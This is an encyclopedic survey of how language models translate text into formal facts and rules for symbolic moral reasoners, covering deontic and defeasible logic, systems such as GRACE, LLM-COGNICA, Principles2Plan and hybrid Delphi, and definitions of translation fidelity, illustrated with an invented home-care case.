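# Faithful translation between symbolic moral reasoners and language model interfaces

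## Symbolic moral reasoners and language models

A symbolic moral reasoner is a program that works out what someone ought to do from facts and moral rules written in a formal language. Researchers were building such programs well before large language models existed. Most of the early ones could not process ordinary text, so a person had to translate each case into formulas first. Language models can now do this translation, so a newer kind of system combines a language model with a symbolic reasoner.

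In such a system, the symbolic program is the reasoning core and the language model is the front end. The front end translates ordinary language into formal facts and rules for the core (inward translation), and translates the core's verdict and proof into an explanation that a person can read (outward translation). The problem with this arrangement is that either translation can change the meaning. For example, if the formal facts misdescribe the case, the core can reason flawlessly and still give the user a correct proof about a different situation. A translation's fidelity is how well it keeps the meaning of its source, and a faithful translation is one that keeps it.

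### Facts, rules and proofs

The smallest thing a core works with is an atom, a single formal statement of fact. SeriousRisk(patient) is an atom. It applies a predicate, SeriousRisk, to a name, patient, and in any given situation it is either true or false. Connectives join atoms into longer formulas: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Quantifiers let a formula cover many individuals at once, with ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "at least one". A rule that everyone at serious risk needs a visit from a nurse becomes:

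∀x (SeriousRisk(x) → NeedsVisit(x))

This language is first-order logic. A core usually comes with a schema, a fixed list of the predicates it can use to describe a case. The core cannot take into account anything about the case that fits no predicate on the list.

The core can derive NeedsVisit(patient) from the rule above and the atom SeriousRisk(patient). This inference is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The reverse inference, from NeedsVisit(patient) to SeriousRisk(patient), is invalid because a patient who is in no danger could still need a nurse to change a dressing. Logicians call such a situation a counter-model, and one is enough to show that an inference is invalid. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

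Solvers are programs that settle such questions mechanically. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type, the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which determines whether any situation would make a formula true. It can also be used to test entailment and equivalence. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, one gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The conclusion follows if they cannot all be true at once. Two formulas φ and φ′ are equivalent exactly when the solver finds that ¬(φ ↔ φ′) cannot be true, where ↔ means "if and only if".

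None of this depends on what the symbols mean. Brunello and colleagues give the example of a formula about a cube. Nothing in the formula determines whether Cube(x) means "x is a cube" or "x is a room", and replacing Cube with P₁ leaves the logic unchanged. Likewise, a solver would treat SeriousRisk no differently if it were named P₇. A gloss in ordinary language, outside the logic, connects the symbol to actual falls and hips, and whoever fills in the atoms has to apply that gloss correctly.

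### Duties and exceptions

Deontic logic supplies a vocabulary for stating moral duties. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first workable system in 1951. Later systems based on it add deontic operators to ordinary logic: O(A) for "it is obligatory that A", P(A) for "it is permitted that A" and F(A) for "it is forbidden that A". The last two can be defined using O, since F(A) is equivalent to O(¬A) and P(A) to ¬O(¬A). The standard system also has an axiom that rules out directly conflicting duties: if A is obligatory, then ¬A is not. There are many deontic logics, and the choice among them matters, but these basics are enough to follow a simple case.

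Most moral rules also have exceptions. People ought to keep promises, but not when keeping one would lead to someone's death. A defeasible rule can express this without listing every exception in advance, as a strict rule must, because it holds only until an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. *Representation results for defeasible logic* gives an example with two defeasible rules, one supporting the conclusion that a bird flies and the other that it does not. Neither conclusion follows if the rules are unranked. If the second rule outranks the first, it follows that the bird does not fly.

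*Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* defines a defeasible theory as a finite set of facts, a finite set of rules and a ranking of the rules. In this ranking, r₁ > r₂ means that r₁ overrules r₂ when both apply. The ranking must not contain cycles, or two rules could each rank above the other.

A missing fact can do more harm under defeasible rules than under strict ones. With strict rules, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any. A core that lacks a fact will draw too few conclusions, but it will draw no false ones if its rules and remaining facts are true. With defeasible rules, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, so a core given only true facts can still reach a verdict that the full list of facts would have overturned. This is a serious problem for moral reasoning because short descriptions of cases tend to leave out exceptions.

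### Machine ethics before language models

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines treat people in morally acceptable ways. It took shape in the mid-2000s, and much of its early work relied on logic. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected.

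They preferred logic for several reasons. Ethicists already state their theories in declarative sentences and argue from them, so logic suits the material. The more important reason was trust. Running software on test cases can build confidence in it, but it can pass every test and still fail on the next case. The other way to gain confidence is to prove in advance what the software will do.

Bringsjord and colleagues set their demonstration in an intensive care unit, where two robots look after two patients. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to free organs for five people on waiting lists. The other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The researchers wrote four candidate ethical codes as formulas and checked whether the best outcome, in which neither robot harms its patient, followed from each. It followed only from the code that obliges the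 first robot to keep the life support running and the second to deliver the drug.

A symbolic core is appealing because its rules are written down, so a nurse or a hospital lawyer who dislikes one can point to it. The same facts and rules yield the same verdict on every run, and each verdict has a proof that shows which rules produced it.

But the demonstration begins with formulas that already include symbols for switching off life support and delaying medication, so nobody has to read a chart and decide whether a twenty-minute wait counts as a delay. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that machines "are unable to work directly with natural language" and that they expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future. The proof's guarantee therefore applied only after a human had translated the situation into formulas.

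*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that logical reasoning was the most frequent technique. About 36% of the machines took their cases as logical formulas. Only 27% processed their input automatically, and the rest depended on a person to prepare it. W.D., a program that weighs several moral duties against each other, required its user to put a number on how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty. SIROCCO, a program for engineering ethics, accepted new cases only in a purpose-built notation, the Ethics Transcription Language.

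Much of the moral judgment in W.D. happens before the program runs. Someone must first make the difficult judgment of how badly an action violates a duty, and the program then adds up the results. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that systems following predetermined principles behave predictably, but they also warn that people must interpret moral knowledge before a machine can use it, and that this step risks losing or misrepresenting information. The translation problem therefore existed before language models, when people entered the inputs themselves.

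### What a language model adds

A language model can supply the formal input that a symbolic moral reasoner needs. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* proposes using a language model to extract the morally relevant features from a text and a symbolic model to reason over them. It combines the two because symbolic models of moral judgment can be inspected but need a formal specification of every problem, while language models can handle ordinary text but, on this view, fall short as models of human moral reasoning. The language model can also do much more than extract features. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model finds the moral dilemmas in a passage and writes the competing duties as constraints for the solver Z3.

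The inward step is generally called autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Researchers began applying formal representations to human language in the 1960s and 1970s, and their work led to semantic parsing, the field that turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Early systems relied on hand-written rules or on controlled languages, which are restricted forms of English with little room for ambiguity. According to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), researchers now mostly use large language models for the translation, on the grounds that these models are naturally good at it, and leave the reasoning to a formal tool.

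Even a perfect translator has to choose between correct formalizations of the same sentence. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam." One formalization uses a two-place predicate, Passed(x, y), where x is a student and y is an exam. Another uses a single-place predicate, PassedSomeExam(x). Both are correct, but the second leaves no way to record which exam a student passed, and later reasoning cannot recover it. The choice of predicates therefore determines which differences between cases the symbolic core can represent.

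Formal tools also give limited help in catching mistakes. A syntax checker will reject a formula with a missing bracket, but standard theorem provers cannot check whether a well-formed formula captures what the sentence meant. Brunello and colleagues call this kind of checking an open challenge. Frontier reasoning models still get strong results, according to the survey, when they are given the predicates and their meanings beforehand. A moral reasoner with a fixed schema roughly provides these. The remaining task is to decide which of the predicates are true of the case, which can be the hard part.

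### A worked example: the home-care assistant

The following case is invented. An older person lives alone with a home-care assistant, a program that can send messages to the family. One morning the assistant reads:

> I fell again last night, the second time this week. I'm fine. Please don't tell my daughter.

The core's schema has two predicates for describing the situation. Request means that the user has asked the assistant to keep the matter from the daughter. SeriousRisk means that the user faces a serious risk of injury. (With only one user, the atoms need no names in brackets.) A third symbol, Tell, stands for the assistant's telling the daughter about the falls. There are two defeasible rules, with ⇒ as the arrow for a rule that can be defeated, and a ranking:

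- r1: Request ⇒ O(¬Tell)
- r2: SeriousRisk ⇒ O(Tell)
- r2 > r1

In words, a request for confidentiality makes it obligatory not to tell the daughter, a serious risk of injury makes it obligatory to tell her, and the second rule takes priority if both apply.

Suppose first that the front end translates the message into two atoms, Request and SeriousRisk. Both rules apply, and their conclusions conflict because the assistant cannot have both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. The core applies the ranking, in which r2 outranks r1, and concludes O(Tell), meaning that the assistant should tell the daughter.

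Now suppose that the front end produces only Request. This could easily happen, because the message contains an explicit request but never uses the word "risk", and "I'm fine" sounds like a denial. This time r1 applies and r2 does not, because r2's condition is not among the facts, so there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve. The core derives O(¬Tell), which means that the assistant should keep quiet.

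One missing atom has reversed the verdict, but a check of the core would find no error because the inference is valid. The second conclusion, a duty of silence, follows from the rule r1, the atom Request, and the premise that no stronger rule applies against r1. That last premise is true for the atoms the core received but false for the person who fell twice in a week.

Someone might reasonably object that r2 should not outrank r1, because a competent adult is entitled to decide who hears about a fall. A symbolic core makes this objection easy to address, since the ranking is one line long and anyone who disagrees can propose to change it. But the atom would still be missing after the change, and the user would not easily notice the omission. An outward translation of the second proof might read, "You asked me to keep this private, and I have a duty to respect that." This accurately reports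 the proof but does not mention the falls.

An extra atom causes an equally serious error in the opposite direction. If the message had been about a dropped cup and the front end had still produced SeriousRisk, the core would have used the same rules to derive a duty to break a confidence, with an equally valid proof.

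## How a moral reasoning core is joined to a language model

In the home-care example, people write the rules, the language model supplies the facts, and the core's proof is translated into a sentence or two of English. Researchers have also used the language model to translate the moral rules instead of the facts, or to draft the rules itself. In other designs, a learned model supplies moral judgments, and the core only has to reconcile them.

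The division of work affects which mistakes can happen and who could catch them. A mistranslated rule can cause more errors than a mistranslated fact, because it can affect every verdict that depends on it instead of just one. But a person can check a rule once, before anyone relies on it, whereas the facts change with every message.

### Facts in, permitted actions out

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt"), which wraps an existing AI agent in a layer of explicit moral reasoning. They argue that in most current agents, a single learned policy determines both how to reach a goal and whether doing so is acceptable. As a result, nobody can see which moral considerations produced an action, and a person who objects to the action has no particular rule to dispute. They call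 this the flattening problem.

GRACE's reasoning core, the Moral Module, works out which types of action are permissible in the current situation. A separate Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, then picks the permitted action that best serves the agent's goal. A third module, the Guard, blocks any proposed action that fits no permitted type, such as a call reporting self-harm to a non-emergency number. A Moral Advisor, who could be a human overseer or a committee of experts, watches what the agent does and corrects the Moral Module's rules.

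The Moral Module uses a form of default logic that the philosopher John Horty developed for reasoning about what people ought to do. In this framework, a reason is a fact that counts in favor of an action, and a default is a defeasible rule that links a kind of fact to the kind of action it favors. Jahn and colleagues define a reason theory as a set of reasons, a set of defaults and a priority ordering over the defaults. The reasons have parameters, so Private(x), for instance, can apply to any piece of sensitive data x. When a message arrives, the module fills in the parameters, keeps the defaults whose conditions hold, and uses the priorities to resolve conflicts between them.

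Their running example is a hypothetical therapy assistant called TherapAI. (They stress that they are not endorsing the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.) It starts with two defaults, given here with words in place of the original letters:

- δ1: Private(x) ⇒ Protect(x)
- δ2: Wish(x) ⇒ Follow(x)
- δ2 > δ1

The assistant should protect sensitive data and follow the patient's explicit wishes, and wishes take priority if the two conflict.

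A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals where the patient will be, and location counts as sensitive data, so the module derives Private(location). The patient has not asked for anything, so the module derives no wish. Only δ1 applies, and the only permitted type of action is to protect the location. The assistant cannot send help to the park without disclosing that the patient is there, so it does nothing.

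The Moral Advisor objects. The feedback has three parts: what the assistant did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk) and the reason (the harm was foreseeable). The module has no default connecting that reason to that action, so it adds one:

- δ3: Foreseeable(x) ⇒ Report(x)
- δ3 > δ1

The procedure ranks the new default, δ3, above every default that applied in the criticized case, so δ3 outranks δ1. Because δ2 did not apply in that case, the procedure does not rank it relative to δ3.

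This gap matters for the next message, which repeats the first but adds the patient's plea not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. The duty to report defeats the duty to protect the location, as the advisor intended, but it also conflicts with the patient's wish, and no priority resolves that conflict. The Moral Module therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. It might estimate how likely the patient is to carry out the plan, or whether an intervention would succeed.

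Jahn and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, because a neural network can weigh probabilities that the logic does not represent. It also leaves the hardest moral choice in the example to the part of the system that nobody can inspect. An advisor who disliked the result could add a ranking of δ2 and δ3, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

The advisor's corrections also depend on the inward translation. Suppose the module had mistranslated the first message as including a wish to be left alone. Then δ2 would have applied too, the correction would have placed δ3 above it, and the second message would have produced a clear duty to report. That error would have helped the patient, but an error could just as easily install a bad priority, which would stay in the theory after people had forgotten the message that caused it.

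#### The interface challenge

Moral reasoning concerns types of action, such as respecting someone's privacy, but an agent carries out concrete operations, such as dialing a number or generating the next few words. The same operation can fit many descriptions, only some of which matter morally. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same bodily movements amount to moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder.

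This leads to what they call the interface challenge, which has two parts. The system must determine which types of action are permissible, reasoning about actions under their morally relevant descriptions. It must then ensure that the agent's concrete operations amount to an action of a permitted type. They point out that the second part is difficult when an action's effects are uncertain.

The first half includes translating a patient's words into formal reasons, which receives much less attention than the logic. In the worked example, a function updates the module's internal state when a message arrives, and the new state contains the morally relevant facts. Jahn and colleagues leave open how this function would derive Foreseeable(harm) from "will hurt myself", or how it would handle a vaguer message such as "I can't keep going like this." The advisor's feedback is poorly suited to correcting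 mistakes at this step. If δ3 had already been in the theory and the module had failed to derive Foreseeable(harm), the advisor would have called for a rule that was already there.

#### What exists so far

The therapy cases are only illustrations, but parts of the design have been implemented. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that learns to deliver packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. The agent can knock people off the bridge into the river, and people who have fallen in will drown unless it rescues them. It starts without the relevant moral rules and learns them from a moral judge, which names the reason the agent overlooked. In the experiments, the judge was a rule-based program. The agent learned to derive its duties from this feedback and act on them. It received no natural-language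 input, so the experiments do not test the translation of language into moral facts.

Dargasz released two further proofs of concept in January 2026, one applying GRACE to reinforcement learning and the other, called guardiance, applying it to language models. Jahn and colleagues cite them as evidence that the approach is feasible but give no figures for how accurately the language-model version identifies the morally relevant facts in a text. When their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they were still developing a full implementation. They plan to measure how reliably agents follow the specified norms, how much the moral layer reduces performance, and how well the system takes advice from real human overseers.

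### Rules in restricted English

*LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026) uses the language model to translate rules. A developer starts with a decision policy in ordinary English, and the model rewrites it in a controlled form of English with fixed sentence patterns. A program converts these sentences into symbols, and an argumentation engine reasons with the symbols. The engine produces an explanation in stilted but readable English, and the language model rewords it.

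The controlled language has seven sentence templates. "IF … THEN …" states an ordinary rule. Adding ALWAYS strengthens the rule, and adding MAYBE weakens it. Other templates express exceptions (UNLESS), necessary conditions (ONLY IF) and what to do when no condition applies (NORMALLY). The language doesn't allow the word "or", so the model has to split a rule about admins or managers into two rules.

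The model follows a fixed procedure for each sentence of the policy. It identifies the conclusion, matches it to the developer's list of options, then finds the conditions and selects a template. The list works like a small schema, so if it contains "allow call" but has no entry for refusing one, the model must turn "deny call" into "NOT allow call".

Koumi and Kakas chose English as the intermediate language so that developers could check the translation without learning formal logic. Their main example is a policy for handling requests. It directs all requests to a helpdesk, says that only requests from collaborating agents will be accepted, and requires that requests without the necessary approvals be sent back. It also makes special provision for department managers. Two of the five translated rules are:

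- IF the request is via the helpdesk THEN accept request.
- ONLY IF the agent is a collaborator THEN accept request.

The engine builds arguments for and against each option. An option succeeds if its arguments can withstand every counterargument, and an argument can withstand only counterarguments that are no stronger than it is. Some strengths come from the templates. For example, an ONLY IF rule beats a plain IF rule, and an ALWAYS rule beats a rule with no such marker. Suppose a request arrives through the helpdesk from someone who is not a collaborator. The first rule supports accepting it and the second supports rejecting it. The second is stronger, so the engine rejects the request, and its explanation includes both the winning reason and the reason it outweighed.

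That is more informative than the explanation in the home-care example, which mentioned the request for privacy but left out the falls. However, the engine can report a losing reason only if that reason was among its inputs.

#### Unknown facts

The engine can also reason about missing facts. Suppose a collaborator sends a request through the helpdesk, and nobody has said whether it has the necessary approvals. The first rule supports accepting it. But the engine can also test the assumption that the approvals are missing, which would support sending the request back. It then reports that the decision depends on the approvals, and a person or another program can check them.

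This could help with missing atoms. If the message about the falls were translated into only the atom Request, such a core could treat SeriousRisk as unknown instead of false. It would then report that the duty of silence depends on there being no serious risk, which might prompt someone to reread the message. The drawback is that the core would raise many such questions, since a short message leaves most exceptions unmentioned.

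Koumi and Kakas compared the engine with a language model on 80 scenarios where the right answer under the rules was "maybe". In some, a necessary condition or an exception was unknown, and in others two equally strong rules conflicted. The engine answered "maybe" every time, as its design guarantees. OpenAI's o3-mini, given the same controlled English, answered "maybe" in 40% of the scenarios, and in 41% with more reasoning effort. Current models are far stronger than o3-mini, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how they would perform.

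#### How often the translation needed repair

Koumi and Kakas write that the reliability of solutions "with respect to this translated policy is absolute". This is a claim about validity, so the solutions are reliable for the original policy only if the translation matches it. Their helpdesk example gives some reason to doubt that it does. The original policy specifies where people should send requests, but the first translated rule is that requests sent there are to be accepted. The original never states that acceptance is the default, though a reader might assume it. The engine relies on this rule when it finds a case for accepting a collaborator's request.

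Both versions are in English, so a developer can compare them and see the change. The system also offers three automatic aids. The first checks that every sentence fits a template, and a language model repairs those that do not. The second uses text embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to score how similar the translation is to the original. The third searches the translated rules for conflicts. In the helpdesk policy, it finds that a department manager's request must always be accepted and that a request without approvals must always be returned. These rules conflict when a manager submits a request without approvals, so the developer can exempt managers or require approvals from them too. This conflict was already in the original policy. The search cannot detect a rule that departs from the source, because it examines only the translated rules.

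To see how often the translation went wrong, Koumi and Kakas had language models write 550 policies, more than half of them two or three sentences long, and had o3-mini translate them. They reviewed every translation by hand and changed 203 (37%) to bring them closer to the original policies. Longer policies needed changes more often.

The model handled exceptions fairly well but did much worse with the strength of rules. Among policies that combined ordinary rules with strong ones, 91% of the translations needed changes. The model had difficulty when no single word marked a rule as overriding the others and a reader had to infer this from several sentences. This is worrying for moral rules because people rarely state their priorities. Someone who says "keep your promises" and "help people in danger" probably thinks the second duty can override the first, but hasn't said so.

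The similarity scores were a weak guide to whether a translation needed changes. The chance that it did was about 35% to 40%, whether its score was high or low.

These results come from an older model and machine-written policies, mostly about practical decisions rather than moral dilemmas. A newer model might do much better, but a real hospital's moral guidelines might be harder than anything in the test. Koumi and Kakas also say that the model can accurately reword the engine's explanations with a simple prompt, but they report no test of this.

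### Rules drafted from principles

A developer using LLM-COGNICA must already have a policy. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) instead starts from broad principles, such as beneficence and privacy, and uses a language model to propose the rules. The symbolic part is a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The system is for settings such as elderly care, firefighting and self-driving cars.

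Zhong and colleagues give the example of a car deciding whether to take an unauthorized shortcut. The shortcut may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip, even though the same principle of beneficence applies to both. Somebody has to work out what the principle requires in each situation, which is laborious to do by hand for every planning problem.

On the first of four pages, the user uploads files that describe the planning problem, states the initial situation and any assumptions, and enters the principles. The language model then drafts ethical rules in English. Each rule has features that count for or against an action. Dishonesty, for example, counts against it.

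On the second page, the user edits the draft by adding, removing or changing rules, and can read the model's explanation for each rule it proposed. The user also rates each feature's importance from 1 to 5. The language model turns the finished rules into code in PDDL-Ethical, an extension of a standard planning language. The third page shows this code next to the English rules so the user can compare them. The system then converts the code into ordinary planning code, in which ethically significant actions carry costs, and runs the planner. The last page shows the resulting plan beside the one the same planner produces without ethical rules.

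The language model does two jobs here. It translates English rules into code, which can be judged by whether it keeps each rule's meaning. It also turns "beneficence" into a rule about shortcuts, which is closer to moral interpretation. The word does not specify when a car may break traffic rules, so the model has to add moral content that was not in the source, and that content can be judged only by the user's own view of what beneficence requires.

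This makes the user's review more important than in LLM-COGNICA, where a developer can compare the translation with the original policy. A Principles2Plan user has no original list of rules to check the draft against. The user can see a bad rule in the draft, but will notice a missing rule only by thinking of it independently. Zhong and colleagues report no study of whether users manage this.

Asking the user to set the priorities makes sense given the LLM-COGNICA results, because o3-mini translated the strength of rules worst, and here a person states it directly as a number. But the numbers then pass through the code, and the final step turns each rule into a cost, which discourages an action without ruling it out. If every route to the goal involves some dishonesty, a planner that only minimizes costs will return the lowest-cost dishonest plan, whereas a strict prohibition would have left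 it with no plan. A user who meant "never deceive the patient" might not expect this.

Someone could catch such a problem on the code page, but they would need to know planning languages. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their intended users, who include experts in fields like elderly care, are unlikely to have this knowledge. A care nurse could judge the English rules well without knowing whether the code matches them. The side-by-side plans help somewhat because the nurse can see what the rules changed, but a plan that looks right for one patient is only limited evidence that the code will work properly for the next.

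The available figures come from the earlier pipeline that Principles2Plan builds on, run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules had a similarity score of 0.82, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues describe these results as promising but "not exceptional". The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, one of the two embedding methods that Koumi and Kakas found to be of little use for identifying which translations needed repair. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but 0.82 is hard to interpret as a measure of fidelity.

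### Moral judgments as input

In the hybrid version of Delphi, by contrast, a learned model makes the moral judgments and a symbolic component checks them for contradictions. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained the original Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Given a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news", it responds "it's bad". On situations it had not seen in training, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time.

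Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely would, especially on strange queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". A person can see that new jobs could not outweigh genocide. Jiang and colleagues built the hybrid version to add this kind of explicit reasoning, and it handles a query in four steps:

1. It breaks the event into simpler parts and generates paraphrases of the whole.
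2. It collects judgments about these pieces. Some come from Delphi, and others come from ten moral rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, such as the rule against killing.
3. It arranges the judgments in a moral constraint graph. Each node is a judgment, and the links record logical relations between judgments, namely identity, entailment and contradiction.
4. A solver finds the most consistent way to reconcile the judgments, and the system takes its final answer from the result.

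The last step is a MAX-SAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. The solver searches for the assignment of truth values that satisfies as many constraints as possible, even if they cannot all be satisfied at once. It can therefore set aside a judgment that clashes with most of the others.

In the example "shooting a bear to save your child", Delphi judges "shooting a bear" to be negative, "save your child" to be positive, and the paraphrase "defending your child by shooting a bear" to be neutral. The system's final answer for the whole event is neutral. In another example, someone commits mass genocide to achieve a greater good. "Achieve a greater good" is positive when judged alone, but the graph also contains negative judgments of genocide itself and of a paraphrase of the event, and the rules add more negative judgments.

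Inward translation here consists of the splitting, the paraphrasing and a search for morally relevant details. The system uses COMET, a model that makes common-sense inferences about events, for this search. From "kills a bear", COMET infers that the person wanted to protect themselves and needed to have a gun. These guesses are reasonable, but they are not in the original phrase. If the person killed the bear for its fur, a judgment based on the self-defense inference would be about a different act.

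A person can read the graph and see which judgments conflicted, which is an improvement over a bare answer from Delphi. But the solver favors judgments that agree, and Delphi's judgments are not independent. If Delphi is biased against some group, it will probably show the same bias in every paraphrase. The biased judgments will then reinforce one another in the graph, and only the ten rules can counteract them. Jiang and colleagues found such biases when they tested the original Delphi on about 8,000 statements that people of various identities have some human right. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in 6% of cases about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people.

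Unlike GRACE, Delphi's hybrid version has been tested. Jahn and colleagues summarize the results as better consistency and greater robustness on adversarial scenarios, which are designed to cause errors. Both results describe the system's verdicts, and a system could achieve both while reasoning about a paraphrase that changed the meaning of the event.

*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) applies a similar solver to disagreements between people. Its program extracts moral judgments from many users and combines them using weighted MAX-SAT, in which some constraints count for more than others. Each user has one weight for factual reasoning and another for judgments of character, so a user who argues well does not automatically get more weight on who behaved badly. The extraction step has to score each user's reasoning as well as record their opinion, so mistakes there can change whose opinion counts.

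### Where people can check the translation

LLM-COGNICA and Principles2Plan have a person review the translated rules before they reach the core. This works because rules stay the same from case to case, so an hour of corrections can remain useful for months. Facts are harder to check this way, because a home-care assistant may read dozens of messages a day and nobody will approve the atoms for each one in advance. The assistant could ask the user to confirm them, but in the example this would mean asking someone who had just written "I'm fine" whether they were at serious risk. In GRACE, the advisor normally steps in only after the agent has acted, which may be too late for the patient in the park.

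The evidence for the four designs is uneven. Koumi and Kakas tested the translation of rules directly. Delphi's hybrid version was tested on its verdicts, Principles2Plan relies on figures from an earlier pipeline, and the therapy assistant in GRACE is only an illustration. None of the figures above measures how well a system extracts the morally relevant facts from a message, which is the step that failed in the home-care example.

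| System | What the language model translates | Who writes the rules | Where a person can inspect the translation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Facts: the patient's message into formal reasons, by a method the design leaves open | The designers, with corrections from the Moral Advisor | In the reasons the Moral Module derives, and in the agent's behavior afterwards | Therapy cases worked through on paper; proofs of concept; evaluation still to come |
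| LLM-COGNICA | Rules into controlled English; the engine's explanations into natural English | The author of the original policy | In the controlled English, before the engine uses it | 37% of 550 translated policies needed changes; no test of the reworded explanations |
| Principles2Plan | Principles into English rules, and rules into planning code | The language model drafts them; the user edits and ranks them | In the rules editor and, for those who can read it, the code editor | Figures from an earlier pipeline; no user study |
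| Delphi's hybrid version | Events into parts and paraphrases, which Delphi then judges | The researchers, who adapted ten rules from Gert; Delphi's other judgments come from crowdworkers' examples | In the constraint graph | Tests of the verdicts' consistency and robustness |

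## What makes a translation faithful

To count a front end's mistakes, one first has to define a mistake. A translation into a fixed schema always loses some information, so loss alone can't be enough. For example, the message about the falls mentions "last night" and "this week", but the home-care core has no predicate for times. A definition of fidelity should explain why leaving out those times is acceptable but leaving out the danger is a mistake.

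### Equivalence for a purpose

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* defines formalization as turning an expression of an informal language into a well-formed expression of a formal language that is equivalent to the original under a criterion, E, chosen for the task. Formal languages can usually express less than informal ones, so in practice E covers only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. For example, a couple's choice between the opera and a football game can be formalized as a game in which each person receives 0, 1 or 2 units of happiness, depending on what both choose. E requires only that the rules and payoffs be right.

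For a moral reasoner, the aspects that matter are those that affect what someone ought to do, so choosing E is partly a moral decision. A designer who thinks promises matter only for their consequences could accept a translation that omits a promise but keeps the consequences, while a designer who thinks promises are binding in themselves could not accept it.

The framework distinguishes E from V, a test a computer can run to approximate E. For the game, V consists of trying every combination of choices and comparing the payoffs with the correct ones. Few moral texts allow such a complete test, so a translation of a moral text can easily pass V but fail E.

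Even with E chosen, nobody can judge a formula without the glosses for its symbols, and the judgment also depends on background assumptions. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues define a formula as representing a text if, under the stated meanings and background axioms, the formula holds exactly when the text is true.

*Logical Forms* (Brun 2023) shows how to detect an incorrect formula, using the sentence "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" and the formula p ∧ q, where p is Beth's amusement and q is Alf's eating. If both things happened but were unrelated, the sentence is false and the formula is true, so the formula is incorrect. A moral reasoner could easily make the same error by representing "I lied because he threatened me" as Lied ∧ Threatened. Both atoms would be true, but the formula would omit the link that might excuse the lie.

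Another way to test a formula is to see which arguments it supports. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) discusses two such criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. Reliability requires that the formula not make bad arguments valid. Ambitiousness favors formulas that make more of the good arguments valid. If the front end adds SeriousRisk to a message about a dropped cup, the translation is unreliable because it supports conclusions that the message does not. The translation of the message about the falls is not ambitious enough if it omits SeriousRisk.

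### One admissible reading or the intended one

These definitions are easiest to apply when a sentence has one meaning, and many sentences have several. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the example "Every student read a book." Perhaps each student read some book or other, or perhaps there is one book that they all read. Both are admissible readings, meanings that a competent speaker could give the sentence. Clark and Katz therefore set a weaker requirement. If M(N) is the set of admissible readings of a sentence N, a formula φ is acceptable when

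∃I ∈ M(N): φ ≡ I

In words, φ has to be logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a formula is correct only if it allows all the situations the user intended and no others. If the text is ambiguous, the intended situations are those of the reading the user had in mind. No program can check this, because only the user knows the intended reading.

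The weaker requirement is better for judging a translator, since a front end can't be expected to know what a user meant but didn't say. The stricter one is closer to what the user wants. Here, a translation is faithful if it holds in the same situations as its source, under at least one admissible reading and in every respect that matters for the task. Applying this definition requires stating what the symbols mean and what background assumptions are made. If the admissible readings would lead to different moral verdicts, a faithful translation may still not be good enough to act on.

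Sometimes the schema does not allow a faithful translation. Suppose the older person writes, "My daughter pushed me and I fell. Please don't tell her I mentioned it." The home-care schema has no way to represent violence by the daughter. The closest translation is Request and SeriousRisk, from which the core derives a duty to tell the daughter.

Whether to call this translation correct is partly a matter of convention. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had language models judge formulas and told them to accept a formula if it was the best approximation that the given vocabulary allowed. By that standard, the front end's translation is correct. *Contrapuntal Languages* instead calls a formal language adequate for a text only if it contains at least one correct formalization of that text. By that standard, the home-care schema is inadequate for this message,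 which seems the more useful diagnosis. The best approximation could lead to the daughter being told about a fall she caused, so the front end should report that it cannot translate the message.

### What fidelity is not

Several other good properties are easy to mistake for fidelity. An unfaithful translation can have any of them, and most faithful translations of bad material will lack some.

A translation can be syntactically well-formed without being faithful. A translator could render "Please don't tell my daughter" as O(Tell), a duty to tell her, which obeys every rule of the notation but reverses the request. This is why *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematics, counts a formal statement as correct only if it both compiles and is faithful.

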